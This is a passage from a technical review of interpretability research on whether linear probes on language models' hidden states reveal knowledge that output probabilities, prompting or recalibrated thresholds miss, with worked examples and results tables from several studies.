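This example comes from a group of questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. On trivia questions in this group, the probe chose the right answer 53% of the time for the tuned Mistral, 27% for the base Mistral and 35% for the base Llama. A majority vote among the samples scores 0% here by definition, because Orgad and colleagues limited the group to questions where the most common answer was wrong. Where the base Mistral was mostly right, voting scored 100% and the probe 91%.

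Results across all the questions give a fairer comparison. On trivia, the probe did no better than voting, scoring 62% against 65% with the base Mistral, while both methods scored 68% with the base Llama. On maths, the probe scored 60% against voting's 49% with Mistral, and 70% against 62% with Llama. Always taking the most likely token scored only 25% and 30%, so voting achieved most of the probe's improvement without using hidden states. The probe's lead was larger on Winobias, where it scored 83% and 84%, compared with 69% and 73% for the most likely token, and voting did worse than either.

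### What an advantage depends on

In these studies, a probe's advantage over a good output-based score also depended on training it with labelled examples of the same kind of question. When Cho and colleagues trained probes only on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER, the average AUC for each GPT-2 model was 0.50 or 0.51. Probes trained on several other datasets at once reached 0.73 to 0.91 on the tuned models, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on the GPT-2 models. The base models all had fewer than a billion parameters and the tuned ones all had at least a billion, so either size or tuning could explain the difference. Orgad and colleagues found that probes rarely beat the output-based score on datasets they weren't trained on, except when the training and test tasks needed similar skills.

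The advantage may also shrink when the model writes the answers itself. On CommonsenseQA, the internal score for the tuned Qwen2-7B had an AUC of 0.957 on answers that Cho and colleagues supplied, but 0.688 on answers the model had chosen.

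## Can a model recognise an answer that it never produces?

A model can sometimes recognise a correct answer that it never produces, although the most direct evidence comes only from instruction-tuned models. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions. On 7 to 9% of the questions, a linear probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model hadn't written it once. It's less clear that the model can't produce these answers, since a different prompt might have elicited them.

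### Knowledge as a ranking

Most of the probes described so far judge one answer at a time, so they can do well even if the model doesn't represent the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compare answers to the same question. If $A$ is the set of correct answers, $W$ is a set of plausible wrong ones and $S$ is any score for an answer, then

$$K=\frac{\text{number of pairs } (a,w) \text{ with } S(a)>S(w)}{|A|\times|W|}$$

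where $a$ comes from $A$ and $w$ from $W$. K is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the score ranks the right way round, and a tie counts as a failure. (The full definition also averages over different wordings of the question.) K resembles AUC, but AUC usually pools answers from many questions, so a score can raise it by separating easy questions from hard ones. That wouldn't raise K.

A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if K is exactly 1 and 0 otherwise.

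The same model can have a different K for each way of scoring answers. It has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

$$\bar K(\text{internal score})>\max_{S}\,\bar K(S)+\Delta$$

Here $\bar K$ is the average over the facts, the maximum covers every output-based score, and $\Delta$ is a margin that rules out chance differences. A single internal score can satisfy the definition, but it has to beat every possible output-based score, and researchers cannot test them all.

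### Questions, candidates and probe

The three models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each question was about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these four relations because each question has a single unambiguous correct answer that is hard to guess from the many possible ones.

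For each question, the researchers collected the model's greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at every step, and 1,000 sampled answers. For 64% of the questions, these didn't include the gold answer (the one given in the dataset), so the researchers added it by hand. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, judged which candidates were correct. The researchers checked 1,080 of its judgements and estimated that it was over 99% accurate. High accuracy was easier to reach because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by about 60 to 1. But when the judge called an answer correct, it was right at least 90% of the time on every relation.

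The three output-based scores were the answer's likelihood, its length-corrected likelihood, and P(True). The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The length-corrected version is the *n*th root of that product for an answer of *n* tokens.

The internal score came from a linear probe trained on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly with greedy decoding. For each question, the greedy answer was the correct example, and the incorrect example was a wrong answer sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. Using both answers from the same question pushes the probe to learn which answer is right. If the correct and incorrect answers had come from different questions, the probe might instead have learned to detect whether the model knew the answer at all.

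### One question, four rankings

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. It's a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The table shows how Gemma's candidate answers scored.

| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | Length-normalized | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
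| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | 0.041 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **2/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. By likelihood, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", while "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. With length normalization, "Volvo" also ranks below "BMW Group", which lowers K to 2/8. P(True) ranks five pairs correctly. One of the other three counts as wrong only because "Volvo Buses" ties with "BMW Group". If rounding caused the tie, that pair is little evidence about Gemma's knowledge.

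The probe ranks the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, but the probabilities it assigns are low. "Volvo" gets only 0.080, just ahead of "BMW Group" at 0.065, and a cut-off of 0.5 would classify both correct answers as wrong. A K* of 1 therefore means that the order is perfect, though the model's internal state may still only weakly separate true answers from false ones. Crude word matching could also solve this question, since both correct answers repeat the word "Volvo" from it.

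### How large the gap was

The probe had a higher average K than any of the three output-based scores in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its lead over the best of them averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. These percentages are relative, so a K of 0.70 against 0.50 would be a 40% lead.

P(True) was the best output-based score in every combination. The models were therefore better at recognising correct answers when asked about them than their chances of writing those answers would suggest. This is a gap between two kinds of output, so it isn't hidden knowledge in the sense defined above. Only the probe's lead over P(True) counts as that, and in Llama it was small because P(True) worked well. (A threshold offset, which accounted for most of the gap in the logic task that Villuri and colleagues studied, can't lower K if it shifts every answer's score equally.)

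*RankAlign* (2025) offers a way to study the first gap without a probe. It takes many candidate answers and correlates the model's score for generating each one with its score for "yes" in reply to a question about whether that answer is correct. This uses more information than checking whether the model's top answer also gets a "yes".

### Answers missing from 1,000 samples

On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Gekhman and colleagues found that on 9% of all questions, the model never generated the gold answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate. These included 7.2% of all questions on which the model never generated any correct answer and the gold answer's likelihood was below 0.01.

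The paper doesn't explain the difference, but the likelihood condition can't account for much of it. An answer with a probability of 0.01 would be missing from 1,000 samples only about four times in 100,000 ($0.99^{1000}\approx0.00004$). The difference probably comes from questions where the model gave the right answer in another form. In the Volvo example, Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" but did write "Volvo", so the question would fit the first description but not the second.

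The 7.2% is therefore the better figure for answers that the model recognised but never produced. That is about one in eight of the questions on which the model never produced a correct answer. The model may produce some of these answers, but only rarely, since an answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

Luck could explain some of the cases too. A random score would rank the gold answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time. But on the spouse questions, the models gave an average of more than 200 different answers per question, so luck alone would usually not explain those cases.

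I'd be more worried about how the gold answer got into the list, if the aim is to show that the model knows it.

The researchers inserted the correct answer as a clean database label, while the other candidates were the model's own samples, some of them odd. The probe may have learned to use this difference in training, because every correct training example matched its database label and the incorrect ones came from high-temperature sampling. To test this, the researchers could have inserted a wrong label that the model had also never sampled and checked how often the probe ranked it first, but the paper reports no such control.

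### Choosing an answer with the probe

If a probe recognises correct answers, it should be able to pick them out of the samples. The table gives the percentage of questions each method answered correctly.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most common sample | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest likelihood | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
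| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
| Perfect choice among samples | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

On average, the probe was 2.5 points more accurate than the greedy answer, a relative gain of 12%, but only 1.4 points more accurate than choosing by likelihood. Adding the gold answer to the candidates raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%. This can't be used as a method, since it requires already having the answer, but it shows how much accuracy is lost when the gold answer is missing.

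The size of the gap in K predicted these gains poorly. Gemma had the largest gap but gained only 1.0 point over its greedy answer, while Llama had the smallest and gained 3.3. The comparison leaves out P(True), the strongest output-based score, so it doesn't show whether the improvement required hidden states.

### What the comparison leaves open

The definition requires the probe to beat every output-based score, and it beat three. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* proposes another output-based measure, Hits@k, which checks whether the correct answer appears among the high-probability candidates in the model's token-level output. The correct answer often appeared there when the model's reply was wrong or "unsure". Hits@k doesn't rank whole answers, so it can't replace K directly, but this result suggests that the three scores may have missed some of the information in the outputs.

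Gekhman and colleagues also used only one wording of each question, although their definition averages over many. They didn't optimize the accompanying instruction, and they acknowledge that a carefully written one might do significantly better.

They chose instruction-tuned models because those are the ones people use. There doesn't seem to be a published test of K on base models, or an independent replication on tuned ones. The gap could be larger or smaller in base models than in tuned ones. Orgad and colleagues found that P(True) did poorly on the base version of Mistral-7B, which would give a probe more room to outperform it. But Khalil and Mourad found that base models were more likely than their tuned versions to produce a correct figure at least once in several samples, so fewer known answers might go unsampled.

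### Would another prompt produce the answer?

Later work, some of it by the same researchers, suggests that many missing answers depend on how the question is asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 post-trained models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that led up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer questions about it in two wordings and in both directions, for example where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

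GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but without a reasoning step they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Questions that reversed the order in the source text were harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original order and 74% in reverse. Reversing multiple-choice questions made them no harder for any of the 13 models, so the models could often recognise answers that they failed to generate.

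Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right context may elicit knowledge that seems available only from a model's internals. That seems plausible, but they didn't train probes to check whether the knowledge found in the internals overlaps with the knowledge that context elicits. Picking one of four options is also much easier than ranking an answer above hundreds of others.

Letting a model write before it answers can also help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, post-trained models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question, and some of the questions covered relations chosen by the same criteria as in the earlier study. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to produce at least one correct answer, and the advantage often grew with more samples.

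Part of the benefit came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on those questions rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Recalling related facts also helped. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name, but answered correctly once the prompt included the facts it had recalled about the earlier kings. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that a small change of instruction, adding "think step-by-step", raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 points on one trivia test and 1.3 on another.

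These results mean that "never produced" applies only to a particular way of running the model. They don't show that reasoning recovers the same answers that a probe ranks first. Showing that would require testing both on the same model and questions.

### Why recognition can come first

Recognising an answer may take less learning than producing it, because a yes-or-no verdict is a choice between two tokens, while a written answer needs the right token at every step. To test this, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) fine-tuned eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters in *The Future of Facts*. They used invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, so that they could control how often each model had seen a fact. All the models learned to verify the facts before they could generate them. With further training on unrelated facts, generation collapsed, while verification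 declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

A similar gap may widen as models improve. *UQ* (2025) found that accuracy at checking answers to hard questions grew faster than accuracy at answering them across OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3. But those questions can require a lot of reasoning, so the result may have little to do with recalling facts.

Davidson and colleagues also found that recognition can mislead. When they changed the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models wrote the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If a test had included only the new answer, the models would have appeared to know it. K would have revealed the problem if the old answer had scored as high as the new one, because K counts a tie as a failure.

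## How much of the gap is already visible in the output probabilities?

In some tests, the output probabilities already contain most of what a probe finds. On the logic task where Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 items, Villuri and colleagues raised its accuracy from 50% to 81.0% by moving the cut-off at which its logit margin counted as YES, while a probe reached 89.8%. In other tests, some of them on base models, probes beat the outputs by a much wider margin, but the largest of those leads are over outputs whose cut-off had not been adjusted.

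### Good rankings, bad answers

Suppose a model gives two true statements logit margins of 6.1 and 5.8, and two false statements margins of 5.0 and 4.2. All four margins are above zero, so the model answers YES every time and gets half of them right. But both true statements rank above both false ones, so the AUC is 1, and a cut-off of 5.4 would classify all four correctly.

The problem here is a threshold offset, which shifts every statement's score by the same amount. Because this leaves the order of the statements unchanged, it can't explain a probe's lead on AUC or the 40% average lead in K that Gekhman and colleagues found. A gap in ranking requires either information that is missing from the outputs or a distortion that affects some scores more than others.

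### Correcting for label bias

Researchers knew about threshold offsets in prompted models before most of the work on hidden knowledge. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied the base model GPT-3 on tasks such as judging film reviews, usually with a few solved examples in the prompt. In the 2.7-billion-parameter version, reordering four examples could raise accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

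They traced this instability to three biases. GPT-3 favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, appeared near its end, or were common in the pretraining text. For example, when it sorted texts into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

The usual result was a simple shift in the output probabilities. With one prompt for film reviews, raising the probability cut-off for "Positive" from 0.5 to 0.68 gave 94% accuracy. Finding the best cut-off takes labelled reviews, so Zhao and colleagues also developed a method that needs none. They replaced the review with a content-free string such as "N/A" and treated any remaining preference for one label as bias.

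In their example, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 0.618 for "N/A". The method divides each label's probability by its probability for the empty input. A review with 0.60 for "Positive" and 0.40 for "Negative" then gets 0.60/0.618 ≈ 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 ≈ 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative". With two labels, this amounts to subtracting a constant from the margin:

$$\log\frac{p_+/0.618}{p_-/0.382}=m-\log\frac{0.618}{0.382}\approx m-0.48$$

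With no examples in the prompt, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news stories by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%. Its accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one text implies another, stayed at 57.8%.

The method depends on the empty input having the same bias as real inputs. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes later methods that use random words from the task's texts or estimate the bias for each class over a batch. It notes that the earlier estimates can be inaccurate when the task involves several sentences.

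### When the answers are different strings

A constant correction isn't enough when every question has its own answer options. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The best option is "Whirlpool bath", but a model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", which isn't an option. If "Puddle" then scores higher than "Whirlpool bath", the model gets the question wrong even though its most probable answer expresses the right idea. GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "U.S. of A." below "Canada".

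Their correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.001 after the question and 0.00001 after the phrase, while "Puddle" has 0.004 and 0.0004. The ratios are 100 and 10, so "Whirlpool bath" now ranks first. Unlike a constant offset, the correction can change the ranking because it adjusts each string separately.

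With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of ARC, another science test.

On BoolQ, every answer is "yes" or "no", so the correction shifts the margin between them by the same amount for every question. It raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy only from 62.5% to 64.0%, and always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.2%. Such a shift can't help much if the margins hardly separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

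Competition between strings may not have been what held accuracy down. To remove it, Holtzman and colleagues reversed a set of questions about causes and effects, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after each of the options. All the scoring methods then gave the same result, as expected. But the largest GPT-3 got only 83.6% right, below both the 85.2% from uncorrected probabilities on the original questions and the 89.2% from corrected ones. The reversed sentences were probably less natural, which may have hidden a benefit from removing the competition.

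Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that competition can't change the answer if the probability left for unlisted strings is smaller than the top option's lead. For example, if the two listed options get probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left for every other string. Even if all of it belonged to synonyms of the second option, that option would reach only 0.45 and still lose.

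When instruction-tuned models saw the options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of their answers on each of three datasets. Listing the options also put more probability on them in base models, but it substantially lowered accuracy for two of those models, OPT-30B and a smaller GPT-3. So putting more probability on the permitted answers doesn't necessarily improve accuracy.

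### Finding the lost verdict

Villuri and colleagues avoided competition between answer strings by having the model answer only YES or NO about a supplied conclusion. (They avoided having models write their own conclusions, because simple features of the written text then predicted correctness about as well as probes did.)

The 1,200 items came from 30 argument structures, each written in 20 subject areas. Each invalid conclusion differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning, such as a negation or two swapped roles. Every probe and fitted threshold was tested on an argument structure that was not used to fit it.

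The margin had an AUC of 0.887, not far below the probe's 0.964, but every margin was positive, and the average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Fitting a single threshold raised accuracy to 81.0%, which closed 31.0 of the 39.8 points between the model's accuracy and the probe's.

The correction doesn't need labels if the evaluator knows that half of the conclusions are valid, because the threshold can then be placed at the median margin, which also gave 81.0%. Burns and colleagues balanced their models' outputs in a similar way in 2022. The "N/A" method did much worse, at 55.9%, because the estimated bias varied by two standard deviations depending on which empty input the researchers used.

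The probe's remaining 0.076 lead in AUC is a difference in ranking, so the offset can't explain it. The hidden states therefore contained some information about the verdict that the margin did not.

Neither score measures logical ability alone, though. Many of the false conclusions sounded less plausible than the valid ones, and a probe given the conclusion without the premises reached an AUC of 0.817. Its AUC was 0.933 when the false conclusions were made by negation and 0.592 when they only swapped roles. On the role swaps, the probe given the full prompt reached 0.915.

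### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

When a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three explanations by comparing the margin with the probe.

| Explanation | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Does moving the threshold help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | yes |
| Concealed | near 0.5 | high | no |
| Absent | low | about as low | no |

A single failure can combine these. Qwen3-0.6B's failure on the logic task, for example, was mostly miscalibration, with a smaller concealed part. "Absent" means only that a linear probe detected nothing beyond what the margin already showed.

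The table leaves out a failure that appeared when the answer labels were arbitrary letters. With "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options, which means it ranked the invalid conclusion above the valid one in nearly every pair. Moving the threshold left accuracy at about 50%, but reversing the answers would have corrected nearly all of the rankings.

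### What prompting changes

Prompt wording often affected accuracy by changing the offset. Villuri and colleagues tested five small post-trained models with three phrasings, four sets of labels and two option orders. In the 90 combinations that used meaningful words as labels, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, the models scored close to chance.

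Some relationship is inevitable, since a model whose margins all lie on one side of zero can only give one answer. Across prompts for the same model, the margin's AUC varied much less than accuracy did, which is more informative. But a threshold fitted to one phrasing worked only partly on another, so an evaluator would have to refit it for each prompt.

Putting solved examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the fitted threshold. With four examples, Qwen3-0.6B's average offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to 0.01, and its accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.9%. The AUC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. These figures exclude the two structures that supplied the examples. The rank correlation between the old and new margins was 0.79, so the examples reordered some items, but most of the benefit came from removing the average offset.

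Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than a threshold could achieve. Villuri and colleagues think the extra text probably added computation. If so, this gain is little evidence of what the model represented before it started writing.

### The maze task

Villuri and colleagues also built a task to rule out plausibility as a cue. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model judges whether the ant ends at a stated position. Each false position was the correct endpoint of another path of the same length, and a probe given only the position scored an AUC of 0.500, which is chance level.

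Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, both only slightly above chance. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

This second result fits poorly with the paper's general conclusion that most hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. The margin's advantage over guessing was less than half of the probe's, compared with more than four-fifths on the logic task. One possible reason is that plausibility reaches the output more easily than the result of a calculation does. Qwen3-1.7B did better on the short paths, with a margin AUC of 0.799, and moving its threshold raised accuracy from 52.5% to 70.9%.

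### Larger models and base models

On the logic task, the probe's advantage nearly disappeared in larger models. The table gives results for the post-trained versions.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answer | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of margin, cut-off at zero | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy of margin, fitted cut-off | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
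| AUC of margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than its margins because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Comparing the probe only with the written answers would have overstated the gap.

The probe's lead over the margin fell from 0.076 to 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B. Part of this drop is a ceiling effect, since an AUC of 0.979 leaves little room for improvement. The share of wrongly ordered pairs that the probe removed fell less, from about two-thirds at 0.6B to about half at 4B. The probe was also right on 63.4% of the 82 items that the 4B model answered wrongly.

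The offset was present before post-training. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B had a margin AUC of 0.91 and an average offset of 2.6 standard deviations. The base version of Qwen3-4B was already centred, with an average offset of −0.2 standard deviations, and scored 91.4%.

The base and tuned versions of the small model received different prompt formats, so post-training may not explain the tuned version's larger offset. When the tuned 0.6B model received the base model's prompt, its margin AUC fell to 0.60. Villuri and colleagues didn't train probes on the base models, so these results show that base models can have a large offset, but not how much a probe would add to a corrected margin.

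### Base models in which probes stay ahead

In *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, Yan, Wang and Pan (2026) trained probes on base models and found much larger gaps. Their main task uses invented words. In one prompt, Ivo is a marn, every marn is a pavo, every pavo is a joto and every joto is bright. The prompt also includes some irrelevant rules. The model has to classify "Ivo is bright" as true, false or unknown, so guessing would score 33.3%.

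They compared three scores. The probe uses the hidden state just before the answer. The label logits are the model's own scores for the three labels at the same point, so they are the closest of the three to the margin in the study by Villuri and colleagues. The string score adds up the log-probabilities of the whole answer, including the closing tag.

They also corrected the string scores by adding a constant to each answer's score. They fixed one constant at zero and chose the other two so that the model picked each of the three answers about equally often on unlabeled examples. For one question whose correct answer was "true", the post-trained Qwen3.5-9B gave "unknown" a score of −3.49, "true" −5.89 and "false" −6.18. Adding 3.25 to "true" and 1.55 to "false" raised them to −2.64 and −4.63, which made "true" the highest-scoring answer.

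The table shows results for the Qwen3.5 base models on questions worded differently from those used to train the probes. Yan and colleagues give corrected scores for only two of the four.

| Base model | Probe | Label logits | String score | String score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 65.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 2B | 65.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | – |
| 4B | 75.1% | 34.7% | 33.3% | – |
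| 9B | 87.3% | 60.7% | 36.1% | 58.6% |

The correction closed about 44% of the gap between the string score and the probe in the 9B model, and about 26% in the 0.8B model. Balancing the answers doesn't alone explain these gains, because the three labels were equally common, so randomly reassigning the same answers would score 33.3%. In the post-trained models, 25 unlabelled examples were enough for most of the improvement.

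The method requires the expected proportion of each label. When Yan and colleagues used slightly wrong proportions, the 9B base model's accuracy fell to 54.1% in the worst case, still above the 36.1% it scored without correction.

### Why the two studies differ

Yan and colleagues attribute the probe's lead over the label logits to a mismatch between the model's output weights and the direction that encodes the answer. Villuri and colleagues found almost no such mismatch at 4B parameters. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Yan and colleagues didn't fit an offset to the label logits.

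A model that chose the same label every time would score exactly 33.3%. Qwen3-0.6B's margin likewise favored the same answer every time on the logic task, giving an accuracy of 50% despite an AUC of 0.887. The label logits of the smaller Qwen3.5 base models may therefore rank the answers well despite a large offset, or they may hardly rank them at all, and accuracy without a correction can't distinguish the two. Reading the label logits at the best position, again with no offset fitted, raised the 4B base model's accuracy to only 51.5%, compared with 84.6% for the probe.

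In the 9B base model, accuracy fell from 60.4% when scoring only the first token of each answer to 36.1% when scoring the whole string. Much of that loss seems to be a further offset, since the correction brought the string score back to 58.6%. The string score's 51-point deficit is therefore a poor estimate of what the output probabilities lack.

An offset probably doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Even after correction, the string score in the 9B model was nearly 29 points behind the probe. Yan and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from distortions that vary between questions, such as competition between answer strings, so two constants can't remove it.

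The tasks also differ. A model can't rely much on plausibility when the words are invented. The same is true of the maze, where the probe also kept a clear lead in ranking. The model's choice may be harder to read from the output when there are three labels instead of two, because the model must also distinguish a false claim from one that the rules leave open. Both differences would favour a larger gap in the study by Yan and colleagues, but neither study varied them while keeping the model and scoring method fixed.

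The correction's effect also depends on the model family. On ProofWriter, which states similar logic puzzles in ordinary English, the correction raised OLMo-2-1B's score from 36.2% to 56.6%. It did not help Pythia-12B, a base model, which went from 34.3% to 33.5%, although a probe trained on 2,000 labelled examples reached 65.2%. This looks more like information missing from the output probabilities than like miscalibration. But the probe may have relied on word patterns, which were a strong cue in the invented-word task, where a classifier that only counted words scored 64.0% on questions with familiar wording.

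The choice of baseline can change the result even within one experiment. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested models that run text through the same layers repeatedly, and predicted whether their eventual answers would be correct. Adding hidden states to a baseline of log-probabilities raised the AUC by 0.153. Adding them to a baseline that also included features of the question raised it by only 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

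## What advantages does a probe have that the stated answer lacks?

A probe usually learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the model answers after seeing a few examples or none. The researcher can also pick the layer where the probe does best, and the training labels may cover facts that come up again in the test. These advantages can widen the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's, even if the model's answers already reflect everything it represents.

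### Labelled examples

A probe learns from labeled examples where to put its cut-off and how the researcher applies each category. Correcting the threshold on the model's output gives the stated answer the first advantage but not the second.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) compared probes with stated answers on a task that makes the effect of labels easy to see, though it isn't about truth. Four instruction-tuned models sorted user requests into eight classes based on whether each needed outside information, processing, or a change to an external system, such as a booking. The prompt explained the rules and gave four solved examples, while the probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests.

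Llama 3.1 8B Instruct classified 68.0% of the test requests correctly when asked, and the probe on its hidden states classified 94.0% correctly. But a classifier trained on the same 1,600 labels got 86.0% using only the words and letter sequences in each request. It had no access to Llama, so labels alone could account for about 18 of the 26 points. The hidden states did add something, since the probe's lead over the text classifiers grew to about 22 points on requests with misleading wording. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or further training might have led the models to give the same labels in their answers.

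Any probing study could easily include a text classifier of this kind as a control. A stricter control is to fine-tune the model itself on the labels used to train the probe. Fine-tuned this way, GPT2-XL beat the probe on two of the three question sets that Liu and colleagues used. But fine-tuning can fail for lack of data. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025), probes on Gemma 2 models sometimes matched human ratings better than fine-tuned versions of those models did. According to the paper, this is because fine-tuning adjusts far more parameters, and fine-tuning should do better than probes once there are enough labels. A probe's lead over a model fine-tuned on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model can't express what the probe finds.

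### Probe capacity

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself instead of reading an answer the model has computed. Even a linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers can usually fit 1,000 training statements with random labels perfectly, because it has more weights than there are statements. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), every probe had an AUC of 1.00 on its training data, but the probes for Gemma-3 4B averaged only 0.67 on new questions from GPQA, a hard science test.

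Testing on new examples exposes this kind of overfitting, but a probe can still memorize whatever the training and test sets share, such as individual words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how easily probes can do this. Their probes labelled words by part of speech, using hidden states from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. ELMo couldn't have learned these tags, so a probe can get them right only by memorizing which tag goes with each word.

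Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with the larger network raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Accuracy on the real tags alone would have slightly favoured the network, which could have scored well mostly by memorizing words, though its low selectivity doesn't prove that it did.

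Selectivity also depends on the hidden states, not only on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on how easily a probe can recover the word from the hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task isn't much like natural language, since a lookup table with no learned weights could solve it for every word in the training set.

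Truth probes need a different control because most statements appear only once. If a researcher shuffles the labels of individual statements, a probe learns nothing that applies to the test statements, so its accuracy should fall to chance however flexible it is. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports this result for 13 models on a three-class task, with an average accuracy of 33.2% on shuffled labels. This is useful evidence against a faulty test procedure, but weak evidence about the probes' capacity.

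A closer equivalent to random word tags gives the same random label to every example that shares some feature. For statements about cities, one could give each city a random label and see whether a probe learns it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns random labels by a token's position in a chain of reasoning. Its real probes predict whether patching in the hidden state from that token will succeed, which is more likely for early tokens. A second control shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they weren't just detecting position.

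### A network with random weights

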